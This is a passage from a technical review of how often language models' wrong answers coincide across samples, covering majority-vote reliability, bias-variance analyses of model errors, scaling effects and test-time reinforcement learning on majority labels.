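Different models can also give the same wrong answer. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different developers solve each problem once and took their most common answer. According to the published rates, when that answer was wrong, all four models had given it about half the time on GSM8K, the easiest test, 9% of the time on MATH-500, 15% on OlympiadBench (a set of olympiad problems), and never on two years of the AIME, where the vote was wrong on 26 of 60 problems. The high share on GSM8K would be expected if faulty answer keys cause many of the few remaining errors. The share was higher on OlympiadBench than on MATH-500, so it does not fall steadily as problems become harder.

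Liu also reports that all four models gave the same wrong answer on 3% of GPQA questions and 14% of MMLU-Pro questions. Those rates are doubtful, because a vote over 12 samples from Qwen3-235B scored only 33% on GPQA and 44% on MMLU-Pro in Liu's test, while the far smaller Qwen3-8B scored 50% and 76% without reasoning in Althoubi's. Qwen3-235B's low scores seem more likely to come from a problem with the prompts, answer options or grading than from a lack of ability.

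On multiple-choice tests, Althoubi's collision rates were much higher than chance. If wrong samples were spread evenly over the three wrong options of a GPQA question, two of them would match a third of the time, but the observed rates were 0.61 to 0.77. MMLU-Pro questions usually have nine wrong options, so an even spread would give about 0.11, yet the rates were almost the same as on GPQA. Extra options evidently do little to spread out errors if the model is likely to choose only one or two of them. A preference for certain option positions may account for part of these rates, as in Ding's audit, but it is less likely to explain the rise with reasoning, because the options were in the same order in both modes.

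Wrong answers to finance exam questions also tend to coincide. *FinExam-10K* (2026) reports model predictions on 369 hard questions with two or three wrong options each. On the median question, 92% of the wrong predictions fell on one option, compared with 61% if they had spread evenly. On 40% of the questions, every wrong prediction was the same.

Comparing GPQA with the AIME cannot isolate the effect of difficulty, because the answer formats differ and people write GPQA's wrong options to look plausible. GPQA also isn't the harder test for the non-reasoning models in the table, since the 8B model was right on 50% of GPQA samples and 19% of AIME samples. These models' higher collision rate on GPQA has more to do with its format and subject than with low accuracy.

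Wrong answers can still coincide when questions are free-form. In the finance study by Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, free-form questions had the highest share of consistent errors. Across all four of the study's tests, 78% of consistent errors were the same wrong answer in every altered version of the question. Wrong answers also coincided in the planning tasks of *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), where models had to write workflows, which are sequences of steps that use software tools. On 25 tasks, Qwen3.5-9B produced a correct workflow but a wrong one won the vote. In an independent run, the same wrong workflow won again on 24 of those tasks.

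For GPT-4o-mini, the recurrence depended more on how the workflows were generated. With repeated sampling, the winning wrong workflow received 68% of the votes on average, compared with 41% under a different generation procedure. On the 22 tasks where the other procedure's vote failed, repeated sampling chose the same wrong winner only 5 times. Some systematic errors thus come from how a model attempts a problem and may become more varied when the method changes.

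### Lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests

Even if wrong answers did not coincide, agreement would become less informative as accuracy on a multiple-choice test approached chance, because some right answers are lucky guesses and no score based on the model's output can reliably tell lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Althoubi uses this to derive an upper limit on AUROC.

Let a be the model's accuracy and c the chance of guessing correctly, such as 0.25 with four options. Suppose the model knows the answer to a fraction K of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. Then a = K + (1 − K)c, so

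K = (a − c)/(1 − c).

Of the right answers, a fraction K/a come from knowledge, and an ideal score ranks all of them above every wrong answer. The remaining right answers are guesses, which rank above a wrong answer only half the time. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

K/a + (1 − K)c/(2a).

Under this assumption, a model with 50% accuracy on a four-option test knows a third of the answers. A third of its right answers are guesses, so the limit is 0.83. The limit falls to 0.61 at 30% accuracy and to 0.5 at chance. With ten options, the limit at 50% accuracy is 0.94.

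Althoubi observed agreement AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.80 on GPQA, where the limits for the same models ranged from 0.74 to 0.93. Every model was at least 0.09 below its limit. Guessing therefore explains only part of why agreement is a weak sign of correctness on hard multiple-choice questions. Some of the rest must come from wrong answers that recur across samples as reliably correct ones do. The formula assumes that a model either answers correctly every time or guesses at random among all the options, which is too simple for questions where it can rule some out.

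### Agreement explained by a stable preference

Collision rates show that wrong samples agree, but not whether the same wrong answer would win in a repeat of the experiment. Zhang, Tang and colleagues tested this on Ding's GPT-4.1 data. They asked how much of the agreement in a wrong vote comes from the model's fixed preference for certain answers to that question. If a model picks the same wrong option 80% of the time, even independent samples will agree strongly on it.

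Many of Ding's questions had several *runs*, each consisting of 50 samples that one student collected. The method works as follows:

1. Set aside one run in which the plurality answer was wrong.
2. Use the other runs on the same question to estimate the model's accuracy and how its wrong samples divide among the wrong answers.
3. Simulate many new runs by drawing independent samples from that estimated distribution.
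4. Keep the simulated runs with a wrong plurality answer and calculate their average vote share.
5. Repeat this for every eligible wrong run, then divide the average simulated vote share by the average actual one.

The result is called coverage. A coverage of 1 means that a stable preference fully reproduces the agreement in wrong votes. A coverage of 0.7 means that simulated wrong votes reach only 70% of the observed vote share. Setting aside the run being predicted keeps it from being used to explain its own agreement.

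For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, the published figures imply that when a run's winning answer was wrong, about 87% of the samples gave that answer. The simulation with a stable preference gives about 79%, for a coverage of 0.92 when calculated from unrounded figures. If errors fell evenly on the three wrong options, the simulated share would be about 38%. Most of the agreement on wrong answers therefore comes from the model favoring a particular wrong option on each question.

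Zhang, Tang and colleagues then collected new data from five open-weight models. They drew four runs of 32 samples per question with a fixed prompt and temperature.

| Model | GPQA accuracy | GPQA coverage | AIME accuracy | AIME coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 39% | 0.90 | 16% | 0.78 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49% | 0.81 | 26% | 0.59 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with chain of thought | 55% | 0.93 | 38% | 0.73 |
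| GPT-4.1 | 47% | 0.92 | 12% | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40% | 1.00 | 1% | 1.06 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 1.01 | 2% | 1.05 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 49% | 1.00 | 22% | 1.04 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 46% | 1.00 | 3% | 1.02 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 47% | 1.00 | 5% | 1.01 |

A stable preference among wrong answers reproduced 81% to 93% of the GPT-4.1 models' agreement on GPQA, but only 59% to 78% on the AIME. For the open-weight models, it reproduced all of the agreement on both tests. Some estimates are slightly above 100% because estimates from a few runs tend to make the leading wrong answer look more dominant than it is. On data simulated from known preferences, the same method overshot by almost exactly the same amounts.

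Low accuracy does not explain the leftover agreement. Qwen3.5-122B was right on 22% of AIME samples, within the range of the GPT-4.1 models, but its coverage was still about 1. Among the GPT-4.1 models, coverage did not fall steadily with accuracy.

The difference between the two groups of models may come entirely from the sampling procedure. Ding's students produced every GPT-4.1 run with prompts they wrote themselves, while every open-weight run used the controlled procedure. Zhang, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that these data cannot separate the effect of model family from that of procedure. The procedure is the more likely cause. When one model is run repeatedly with one prompt, the answer distribution does not change between runs, so independent samples should have coverage of about 1 whatever the model. The open-weight results are therefore mainly a successful check of the method.

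Different prompts can create leftover agreement even when the samples within a run don't influence each other. Suppose one student's prompt leads a model to answer 47 in 90% of samples, and another's leads it to answer 53 in 90%. Each run has a vote share of about 0.9. Averaging over the two prompts makes 47 and 53 equally common, so simulated runs have a vote share of only about 0.5, and coverage is a little over half.

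Two results support this explanation. GPT-4.1 mini without chain of thought had the lowest coverage on both tests, and it also had nearly seven runs per question, compared with about 2.5 for the other GPT-4.1 rows, so its estimates averaged over the most prompts. A simulation that let the preferred wrong answer vary from run to run also reproduced 85% to 101% of the agreement on GPQA and 138% to 210% on the AIME. The overshoot on the AIME means this model of the variation fits poorly, but variation between runs is more than large enough to account for the remainder.

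Four open-weight models had accuracies of only 1% to 5% on AIME, which is another reason for caution. In Althoubi's experiment, Qwen3-8B was right on 19% of AIME samples without reasoning. The two experiments used different AIME problems, but newer models should not do this badly. Truncated or misread answers may have affected the runs.

### Difficulty groups and the strongest agreement

Zhang, Tang and colleagues also sorted the questions for each GPT-4.1 model into five groups by the model's accuracy. On the 37 GPQA questions where nano was right about 13% of the time, voting lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points compared with a single sample. On 36 questions where mini with chain of thought was right about 5% of the time, voting lowered accuracy by 5 points. On 39 questions where mini without chain of thought was right about 24% of the time, voting lowered accuracy by 1 point, which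 could have been chance.

These losses mostly result from how the researchers chose the groups, since a large vote must fail on any four-option question where the model's accuracy is below 25%. Voting can at most reduce the model's single-sample accuracy to zero, a loss of 13 points in nano's group and 5 points in the group for mini with chain of thought. The groups therefore can't show whether wrong answers become more alike as questions get harder.

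Sorting runs by agreement is more useful. The next table compares all runs with the 20% that had the highest vote shares. The factor a/b, calculated from the published rates, is again the amount by which strong agreement multiplies the odds of a right answer.

| Model | GPQA, all runs right | GPQA, top fifth right | Factor | AIME, all runs right | AIME, top fifth right | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
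| Nano | 40% | 55% | 1.8 | 23% | 59% | 4.8 |
| Mini | 52% | 74% | 2.7 | 31% | 74% | 6.5 |
| Mini with chain of thought | 58% | 83% | 3.5 | 44% | 83% | 6.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 59% | 1.6 | 17% | 42% | 3.6 |

Mini's plurality answers were right much less often on the AIME than on the other test, but its most strongly agreed answers were right equally often on both. The factor was higher on the AIME for every model, which would be expected if wrong answers there rarely get enough votes to be mistaken for right ones. However, the top fifth corresponds to a different vote share on each test, so the factors compare relative rather than equal levels of agreement.

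For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, the "top fifth" contains half of all the runs, because all 50 samples gave the same answer in 227 of 450 runs. Only 59% of those unanimous answers were right. Raising the agreement threshold cannot improve that accuracy, since the samples already agree completely.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues also tested a score equal to the probability that two random samples agree, which also reflects how the losing votes are spread. Its AUROC over all the runs was 0.769, compared with 0.770 for vote share alone. When the winning answer was wrong, the samples that disagreed with it were more likely to agree with one another, but taking this into account did not improve on vote share.

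When mini was given the same GPQA question with prompts from two different students, its plurality answers differed 40% of the time. Even when the plurality answer in one run had at least 98% of the votes, the other run had a different winner in 17% of cases. At least one of two different winners must be wrong, so a second prompt can expose some errors that more samples from the original prompt would only repeat.

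On the AIME, the winner differed in 82% of pairs, and in 78% even of those pairs where one run had a vote share of at least 0.84. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 74% accuracy of mini's most strongly agreed AIME answers, because two runs that are both right must have the same winner. The analysis compares answers as text, so it may have counted different ways of writing the same integer as different answers. If so, this would also have lowered the AIME coverage figures for GPT-4.1 by splitting one preferred answer into several.

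## How errors change with model size and reasoning length

Larger models and longer reasoning could change how often wrong answers coincide, but two studies seem to disagree about the direction. Tan and colleagues found that errors repeated in every sample make up a growing share of mistakes as models get larger. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) found that errors are less consistent on questions that take longer reasoning, and that larger models' errors on the hardest questions are no more consistent than smaller models'. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies count different things.

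### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues wanted to know whether advanced AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving unpredictably. They approached this with a standard statistical formula:

error = bias² + variance.

If a model answers a question many times, bias describes how far its average answer is from the correct one, and variance describes how far single answers stray from that average. A model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias. In the version of the formula that Hägele and colleagues mainly use, a model that usually picks the right option and occasionally slips has almost only variance. They add up both terms over all questions and report

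variance fraction = Σ variance / Σ error,

which they call error-incoherence. It is 0 if every error is systematic and 1 if every error is a departure from a right average.

The experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning switched on. The questions came from GPQA, from MMLU (100 from each of its 57 subjects) and from questionnaires about AI safety, such as whether a model would accept being shut down. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the researchers recorded which automated tests each run's code passed.

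They drew at least 30 samples per question because they found that the estimates settle at about that number. On GPQA and MMLU, each prompt began with a few example questions, and they drew three samples with each of ten random sets of examples. Their variance on these benchmarks therefore includes the effect of changing the prompt as well as the randomness of sampling.

### Questions that take longer reasoning

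Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by the average length of a model's reasoning and divided them into groups of equal size. For every model they tested, the variance fraction was higher in the groups with longer reasoning. On SWE-bench, they counted an agent's actions instead, and the fraction also rose with the number of actions, most steeply for o3-mini. On GPQA, the increase was almost identical for all sizes of Qwen3, even though the larger models were more accurate.

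Reasoning length was a poor measure of difficulty for the small non-reasoning model that Bahuguna tested, but it worked better for these reasoning models. Their accuracy fell as their reasoning grew longer, and different models tended to write most on the same questions. GPQA's human-assigned difficulty labels were less useful for predicting length. The models wrote about the same amount on questions from the three hardest categories.

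Lower accuracy alone does not explain the higher variance fraction. Total error was larger on questions with longer reasoning, but the fraction rises only if variance grows faster than the total. Hägele and colleagues plotted bias and variance separately and found that both grew, with variance growing faster. Samples therefore disagreed more on harder questions, and the models' typical answers were also further from the correct ones.

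Agreement fell where errors became more common, so these results support treating low agreement as a warning of error when questions vary in difficulty. They don't show that agreement separates right answers from wrong ones among equally hard questions. Mehta's results suggest that agreement may work less well there, since much of the value of consistency in that study came from telling easy questions from hard ones.

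Hägele and colleagues also compared samples for the same question, which removes differences in difficulty. They split each question's samples at the median reasoning length and calculated the variance fraction for each half. On GPQA, the longer samples had a much higher variance fraction at nearly the same accuracy. The same was true on SWE-bench for runs with more actions compared with runs with fewer.

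This comparison does not establish that longer reasoning causes answers to scatter. Uncertainty may instead lengthen the reasoning, as the model moves back and forth between options. Some questions may also have one option that a short argument supports and several that only a long argument could support.

Experiments that set the amount of reasoning give better evidence about causes than comparisons of samples that happen to differ in length. Companies let users choose a *reasoning budget*, which controls how much a model may write before it answers. Larger budgets improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly lowered the variance fraction for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Naturally long samples had a higher variance fraction than naturally short ones, and this difference was much larger than the effect of the budget.

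Hägele and colleagues drew 320 samples per GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged the answer probabilities in groups of up to 32. Averaging reduced variance in inverse proportion to group size but did not change bias. Voting over many samples does not correct bias either.

### Results for larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU questions, which they grouped by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Accuracy improved with size in every group, and fastest on the hardest questions. The variance fraction fell with size on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, a trend they describe as "noisy".

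As models grew, bias fell at a similar rate in all the groups, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions than on the easy ones. Similar patterns appeared on GPQA and in two other model families, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3. The exception was Llama 3 on MMLU, where the variance fraction did not rise on the hardest questions. Across the Qwen3 results, reasoning length predicted the variance fraction better than model size did.

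A separate experiment gave a clearer trend in a much simpler setting. The researchers trained small models (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a function. Larger models reduced bias much faster than variance. But this task involves thousands of consecutive steps, each starting where the previous one ended, so the result is weak evidence about samples that answer a question independently.

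### What the variance fraction counts

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) object in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that the variance fraction depends heavily on whether the plurality answer is right. Their paper is mainly about models that contradict themselves after narrow additional training, but in an appendix they reanalyse Hägele and colleagues' raw data and give approximate formulas for the multiple-choice results in which each sample is a single letter.

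The formulas use the notation from Ding's audit, where C is the vote share and A is single-sample accuracy. The scoring code gives the chosen letter a probability of almost 1 and every other option 10⁻¹² rather than 0, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. L denotes −ln(10⁻¹²), or about 27.6.

1. A right sample has an error of about 0 and a wrong sample has an error of about L, so the average error is (1 − A)L.
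2. To find the model's average answer, the code averages the logarithms of the probabilities. An option that appears in a fraction p of the samples gets an average logarithm of −(1 − p)L.
3. The code then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The plurality answer takes nearly all of the total, because even a lead of one sample in nine makes an option more than 20 times as probable as its rival.
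4. After rescaling, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability is about −(C − A)L. The bias term, written bias² above, is therefore (C − A)L.
5. Variance is the rest of the error, (1 − A)L − (C − A)L = (1 − C)L.

L cancels when variance is divided by error, so the variance fraction for one question is approximately

(1 − C)/(1 − A).

When the plurality answer is right, C equals A and the fraction is 1, no matter how rarely the model makes a mistake. Graham and colleagues illustrate this with two invented models that each answer a question nine times. One gives the correct answer eight times, and the other gives the same wrong answer eight times.

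| | Correct answer 8 times, wrong once | Same wrong answer 8 times, correct once |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share (C) | 8/9 | 8/9 |
| Single-sample accuracy (A) | 8/9 | 1/9 |
| Error | L/9 | 8L/9 |
| Bias term | 0 | 7L/9 |
| Variance | L/9 | L/9 |
| Variance fraction | 1.000 | 0.125 |

The two models are equally consistent and have the same variance, but their variance fractions are at opposite ends of the scale. The first model's only mistake is a departure from its usual answer, so all of its error is variance and its fraction of 1.0 is correct. But calling this model maximally incoherent is misleading, because it gives the same answer eight times out of nine.

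The measure also gives odd results when answers are spread out. A model that splits its nine answers evenly among three options scores 0.940, while a model that gives the correct answer four times, one wrong answer three times, and the other twice scores 0.997.

Over a set of questions, the variance fraction is approximately the average of 1 − C divided by the average of 1 − A. Questions to which a model always gives the same wrong answer add to the denominator but not to the numerator. If a larger model gets those questions right, the fraction tends to rise, even when its samples disagree less. The next table shows this for two invented models that answer 100 questions. In this example, whenever the plurality answer is wrong, every sample that differs from it is correct.

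| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a right plurality answer | 60 | 90 |
| Vote share on every question | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Single-sample accuracy, all questions | 58% | 86% |
| Variance fraction | 0.24 | 0.36 |

The larger model repeats its wrong answers more consistently than the smaller one, but a larger share of its error counts as variance. Graham and colleagues argue that this effect alone could produce the trend on the hardest questions.

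Better accuracy does not always raise the fraction. Larger models were also more accurate on the easy questions, but the fraction fell. Under the formula, the fraction falls when disagreement shrinks faster than error, which leaves more of the error on wrong-majority questions. The fall on easy questions is stronger evidence than the rise on hard ones because it goes against the tendency that Graham and colleagues identified. It suggests that larger models' remaining errors on easy questions are mostly systematic, though wrong entries in the answer key would have the same effect.

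A high variance fraction also does not mean that voting will correct the errors. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer in 40% of samples, the correct answer in 30% and other wrong answers in the rest. The variance fraction is 0.6/0.7, or 0.86, but a vote over many samples will almost always pick the wrong answer.

### Other measures of disagreement

Graham and colleagues recalculated the results with four other measures.

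| Measure | What it describes | Needs the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Answer entropy | How widely the samples are spread over the possible answers | No |
| Self-disagreement | How often two samples of a question differ | No |
| Flip rate | How often a sample differs from the plurality answer | No |
| Lapse rate | How often a model misses a question that it usually gets right | Yes |

On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The hardest fifth here means the questions on which each family's largest model reasoned longest. The variance fraction was higher for the largest model in Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The four measures also fell with size on GPQA, both on the full set and on its hardest fifth.

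The flip rate is 1 minus the vote share, so larger models had higher vote shares even on the hardest questions. This is compatible with the original results, because if the variance fraction stays level or rises while disagreement falls, total error must have fallen at least as fast. The two papers differ in how they describe that pattern, and the four simpler measures describe it better when the question is whether samples agree.

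*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) also found that larger models answer more consistently. It tested six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on paraphrased questions from four datasets. Reasoning mode made answers more consistent too, although they still varied considerably with it on. Accuracy rose as well, which by itself would make answers more consistent, because correct answers to the same question match.

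These results don't show whether the extra agreement was on right or wrong answers. In Ding's comparison of GPT-4.1 with its mini version, most of the larger model's extra agreement was on wrong answers. To check for this in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 data, the reanalysis would need to separate vote shares on right and wrong plurality answers.

### The authors' response to earlier criticism

A February 2026 post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, raised some of these objections soon after the paper appeared. It argued that the paper and its accompanying blog post confused a narrow statistical measure with incoherence in the ordinary sense. It noted that the variance fraction for Gemma 3 fell with model size in four of five question groups and rose only slightly in the hardest one, and it dismissed the increases for Qwen3 as noise.

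Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, agreed that parts of the blog post were sloppy and revised it. He explained that the measure describes only how much of the error comes from variance, not how total error changes with capability or how consistent a model is when it succeeds. His explanation answers part of Graham and colleagues' later objection, because a model that is usually right can properly score 1.0 under that definition. It does not address their finding that disagreement falls with size.

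Sohl-Dickstein defended the paper's main conclusions. He said the variance fraction has a complex relationship with model size and an "extremely robust" one with task length. He pointed out that two of the three settings in the paper's summary of size effects show a clear increase. One of those uses small models that imitate an algorithm, and the other is a survey in which people ranked animals, organizations, AI models and other people by intelligence and coherence. But only the third setting, in which language models answered MMLU questions, is directly relevant to sample agreement, and its results were mixed.

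In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between model intelligence and the fraction of error due to variance as inconsistent, and the result for reasoning length as their most robust finding. There is also an arithmetic reason to put more weight on the reasoning-length result. Rising accuracy tends to increase the variance fraction as models get larger, but it cannot explain an increase with reasoning length across groups of questions on which accuracy falls.

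### Errors repeated in every sample

Tan and colleagues counted two kinds of error separately instead of using ratios. They tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four Llama models, from 1 to 70 billion. The school science questions came from SciQ and the trivia questions from TriviaQA. For each question, they recorded the answer a model gave when it always chose the most probable token, then drew 15 more answers at random.

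A wrong first answer counted as a repeated error if all 15 samples had the same meaning, and as an inconsistent error if at least one sample differed. The second category is broad, since it includes questions on which 14 of the 15 samples repeated the mistake.

Inconsistent errors became much less frequent as models grew, while repeated errors stayed about level or became slightly more frequent. Repeated errors therefore made up a larger share of all errors, even where their number did not increase. Larger models may make fewer inconsistent errors because they have fully learned more of the facts that smaller models learned only partly. Tan and colleagues suggest that misconceptions common in the training text could persist as models grow, although they did not test this explanation. Larger models may also give some of their old wrong answers more consistently, which would turn inconsistent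 errors into repeated ones.

A growing share of repeated errors does not necessarily make unanimous answers less trustworthy. An invented example with 1,000 questions shows why.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right, samples unanimous | 400 | 750 |
| Right, samples not unanimous | 200 | 50 |
| Wrong, samples unanimous | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong, samples not unanimous | 300 | 100 |
| Share of errors that are unanimous | 25% | 50% |
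| Factor by which unanimity multiplies the odds (a/b) | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Right, given unanimity | 80% | 88% |

Unanimity separates right answers from wrong ones less well for the larger model than for the smaller one. The larger model's unanimous answers are still more likely to be right, because it gets more questions right overall. The weaker separation would matter more on harder questions, where fewer of its answers are right. If only 40% of the larger model's answers were right, and unanimity still multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.9, its unanimous answers would be right 56% of the time.

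### Detecting repeated errors

Tan and colleagues also tested whether common methods of detecting errors can find the repeated ones. One of these methods, *semantic entropy*, measures disagreement between answers that a model gives in its own words. It draws ten samples and groups those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "the capital, Paris" count as one answer. If a fraction pₖ of the samples falls in group k, then

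semantic entropy = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ.

The result is 0 when all ten samples have the same meaning, 0.69 when they divide evenly between two meanings and 2.3 when they all differ. A high value is a warning that the answer may be wrong.

The way the researchers chose the repeated errors guaranteed that semantic entropy would fail on them. The results for other methods are more informative because their scores do not depend on differences between samples. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ.

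| Method | Inconsistent errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, with a second model's activity added | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Repeated errors were harder to detect with every method, but the trained classifier still did much better than chance. The model's internal activity therefore distinguished many repeated errors from right answers, even though the samples did not. Training the classifier requires questions with known answers, and it was less accurate on SciQ (0.73 on repeated errors) when trained on TriviaQA.

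The second model helped partly because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen made a repeated error. This figure excludes questions on which Llama gave the same wrong answer in most but not all of its samples, so the models' mistakes may overlap considerably more. It also comes from a single pair of models, one much larger than the other.

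### From school science to hard problems

Tan and colleagues' results fit those of Hägele and colleagues for easy questions, where the variance fraction fell as models grew. They are much less informative about hard problems, because answering most trivia and school science questions depends on recalling a fact. A model that has learned something false can give the same wrong answer every time.

A model can go wrong in more ways on a long mathematical problem. It may choose an unsuitable method, overlook a case or make an arithmetic error, and each mistake can lead to a different number. This fits the low collision rates on the AIME in Althoubi's experiment. Some hard problems contain a tempting shortcut that repeatedly leads to the same wrong answer, but we can't tell from trivia questions how common such problems are.

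The study also did not sort questions by difficulty, so it shows how errors change as models improve on fairly easy tests, but not how they change as problems get harder for one model. It sampled answers at a temperature of 0.5, which favors the most probable tokens more strongly than a temperature of 1 and probably increased the number of unanimous errors.

### Longer reasoning and switching reasoning on

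*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* reports that wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning switched on, while Hägele and colleagues found greater scatter on questions with longer reasoning. These findings seem to conflict, but they come from different comparisons. Switching reasoning on changes how a model approaches a fixed set of questions. Sorting questions by reasoning length mostly compares easy questions with hard ones, and sorting samples of one question by length compares attempts that may have become long because the model was uncertain.

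The reasoning budget is the closest match to the switch, because in both cases the researchers choose how much a model reasons. Larger budgets slightly lowered the variance fraction for most models, so the two studies agree on this comparison. Deliberately adding reasoning seems to make the remaining errors somewhat more systematic, but when a model reasons for unusually long at a given setting, its samples are more likely to disagree.

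Collision rate and variance can give different impressions of the same answers because collision rate includes only wrong samples, while variance includes every sample that differs from the plurality answer. For example, they could give different impressions of how reasoning changes a model's answers if it answers one question 20 times with reasoning off and 20 times with it on.

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
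|---|---|---|
| Correct samples | 4 | 12 |
| Wrong samples, by answer | 8, 5 and 3 | 7 and 1 |
| Plurality answer | Wrong | Right |
| Collision rate | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Variance fraction | 0.75 | 1.00 |

In this invented case, reasoning raises the variance fraction even though it makes the wrong samples more alike. Seven of the eight remaining errors are identical, but all eight count as variance because the plurality answer is now right. A higher variance fraction therefore does not mean that wrong answers coincide less often. Collision rates for the short and long samples of each question would show whether wrong answers scatter more when a model reasons for longer, but Hägele and colleagues do not report them.

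## Training on majority answers as problems get harder

The audits above measured agreement without changing the model. Test-time reinforcement learning, which Yuxin Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a model so that its answers agree more often. It uses questions without an answer key, often the test questions themselves, and treats the model's most common answer to each one as correct. If agreement is a good substitute for truth, this training should make the model more accurate. Researchers can check whether it does by using an answer key withheld from training.

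### What the training rewards

Reinforcement learning makes outputs that earn a reward more likely. In this version, the training repeats four steps:

1. Draw samples for a question from the current model, often 32 or 64 of them.
2. Take the plurality answer as the majority label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to each sample that matches the label and 0 to the rest.
4. Adjust the model so that samples with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

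The average reward on a question is therefore its vote share, C. Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an update rule that subtracts the average reward from each sample's reward and divides by the standard deviation. A sample that matches the label then gets a weight of √((1 − C)/C), and any other sample gets −√(C/(1 − C)).

Models A and B from the invented counting question both have a vote share of 0.55, so samples that match the majority answer get +0.90 and the others get −1.11. This makes the correct answer, 41, more likely for Model A, but for Model B it rewards the 11 samples that answered 47 and penalizes the five correct ones. The penalty for each non-matching sample grows with agreement, reaching −4.36 at a vote share of 0.95. Once all samples agree, they get the same reward and the question has no further effect on training.

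Training on the majority answer to a single question has the same result as taking a very large vote, except that it changes the model. If training on each question affected only the answers to that question, single-sample accuracy would approach the share of questions whose majority answer is correct. But training on one question also changes the model's answers to others, which can make them more or less accurate.

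### Accuracy after training on easier and harder tests

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found that the share of questions whose majority answer is wrong rises sharply with difficulty. The figures below come from their results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized in mathematics. The wrong-majority rate is 100% minus the accuracy of a 16-sample vote.

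| Test set | Single sample, before training | Vote of 16 | Wrong majorities | Single sample, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 32.7% | 65.0% | 35% | 73.0% |
| AMC | 28.6% | 49.4% | 51% | 48.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 81% | 15.8% |

On the AMC and the AIME, training raised single-sample accuracy to about the level of the initial model's majority vote or slightly below it. On MATH-500, accuracy ended 8 points above that vote, so the model learned more there than its initial majority answers. The rise in wrong majorities from 35% to 81% reflects a lower base rate of correct answers and does not show whether wrong majorities on the AIME were as large as correct ones.

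Liao and colleagues also reported accuracy by MATH-500 difficulty level.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.9% | 33.0% | 36.3% | 32.5% | 22.3% |
| After training | 95.0% | 88.0% | 85.0% | 69.7% | 47.0% |

The model did worse on the easiest problems (first row) than on level 4, so something other than difficulty probably held it back, such as failing to put its answer in the required format. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 65.0% for the same model on MATH problems with a different set-up. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from learning to format answers correctly, which majority labels can teach even when they are often wrong.

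The second row is more informative because people assigned the levels. The fall from 95% to 47% therefore does not result from sorting problems by the model's mistakes. These figures are not the accuracy of the labels, but the two converge as a model's samples come to agree. If the samples nearly all agreed by the end of training, about half of the level 5 labels were wrong.

Average accuracy can hide what happens to rare correct answers. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on its own majority labels for five tests. They also measured how many problems had at least one right answer among 4 samples (GSM8K and MATH-500), 8 samples (AMC) or 16 samples (AIME).

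| Test set | Single sample, before | Single sample, after | Any sample right, before | Any sample right, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.8% | 85.8% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| MATH-500 | 44.4% | 52.5% | 65.0% | 57.8% |
| AMC | 17.5% | 21.1% | 49.4% | 31.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 6.9% | 6.7% | 23.3% | 6.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |

Single-sample accuracy rose by 17 points on the easiest test but did not rise on either AIME. On AIME 2024, before training, the model found the right answer at least once for seven of the 30 problems. After training, it got two problems right in every sample and the other 28 wrong in every sample. Average accuracy hardly changed, but the samples no longer included right answers to five of the original seven problems for a separate checker to pick out.

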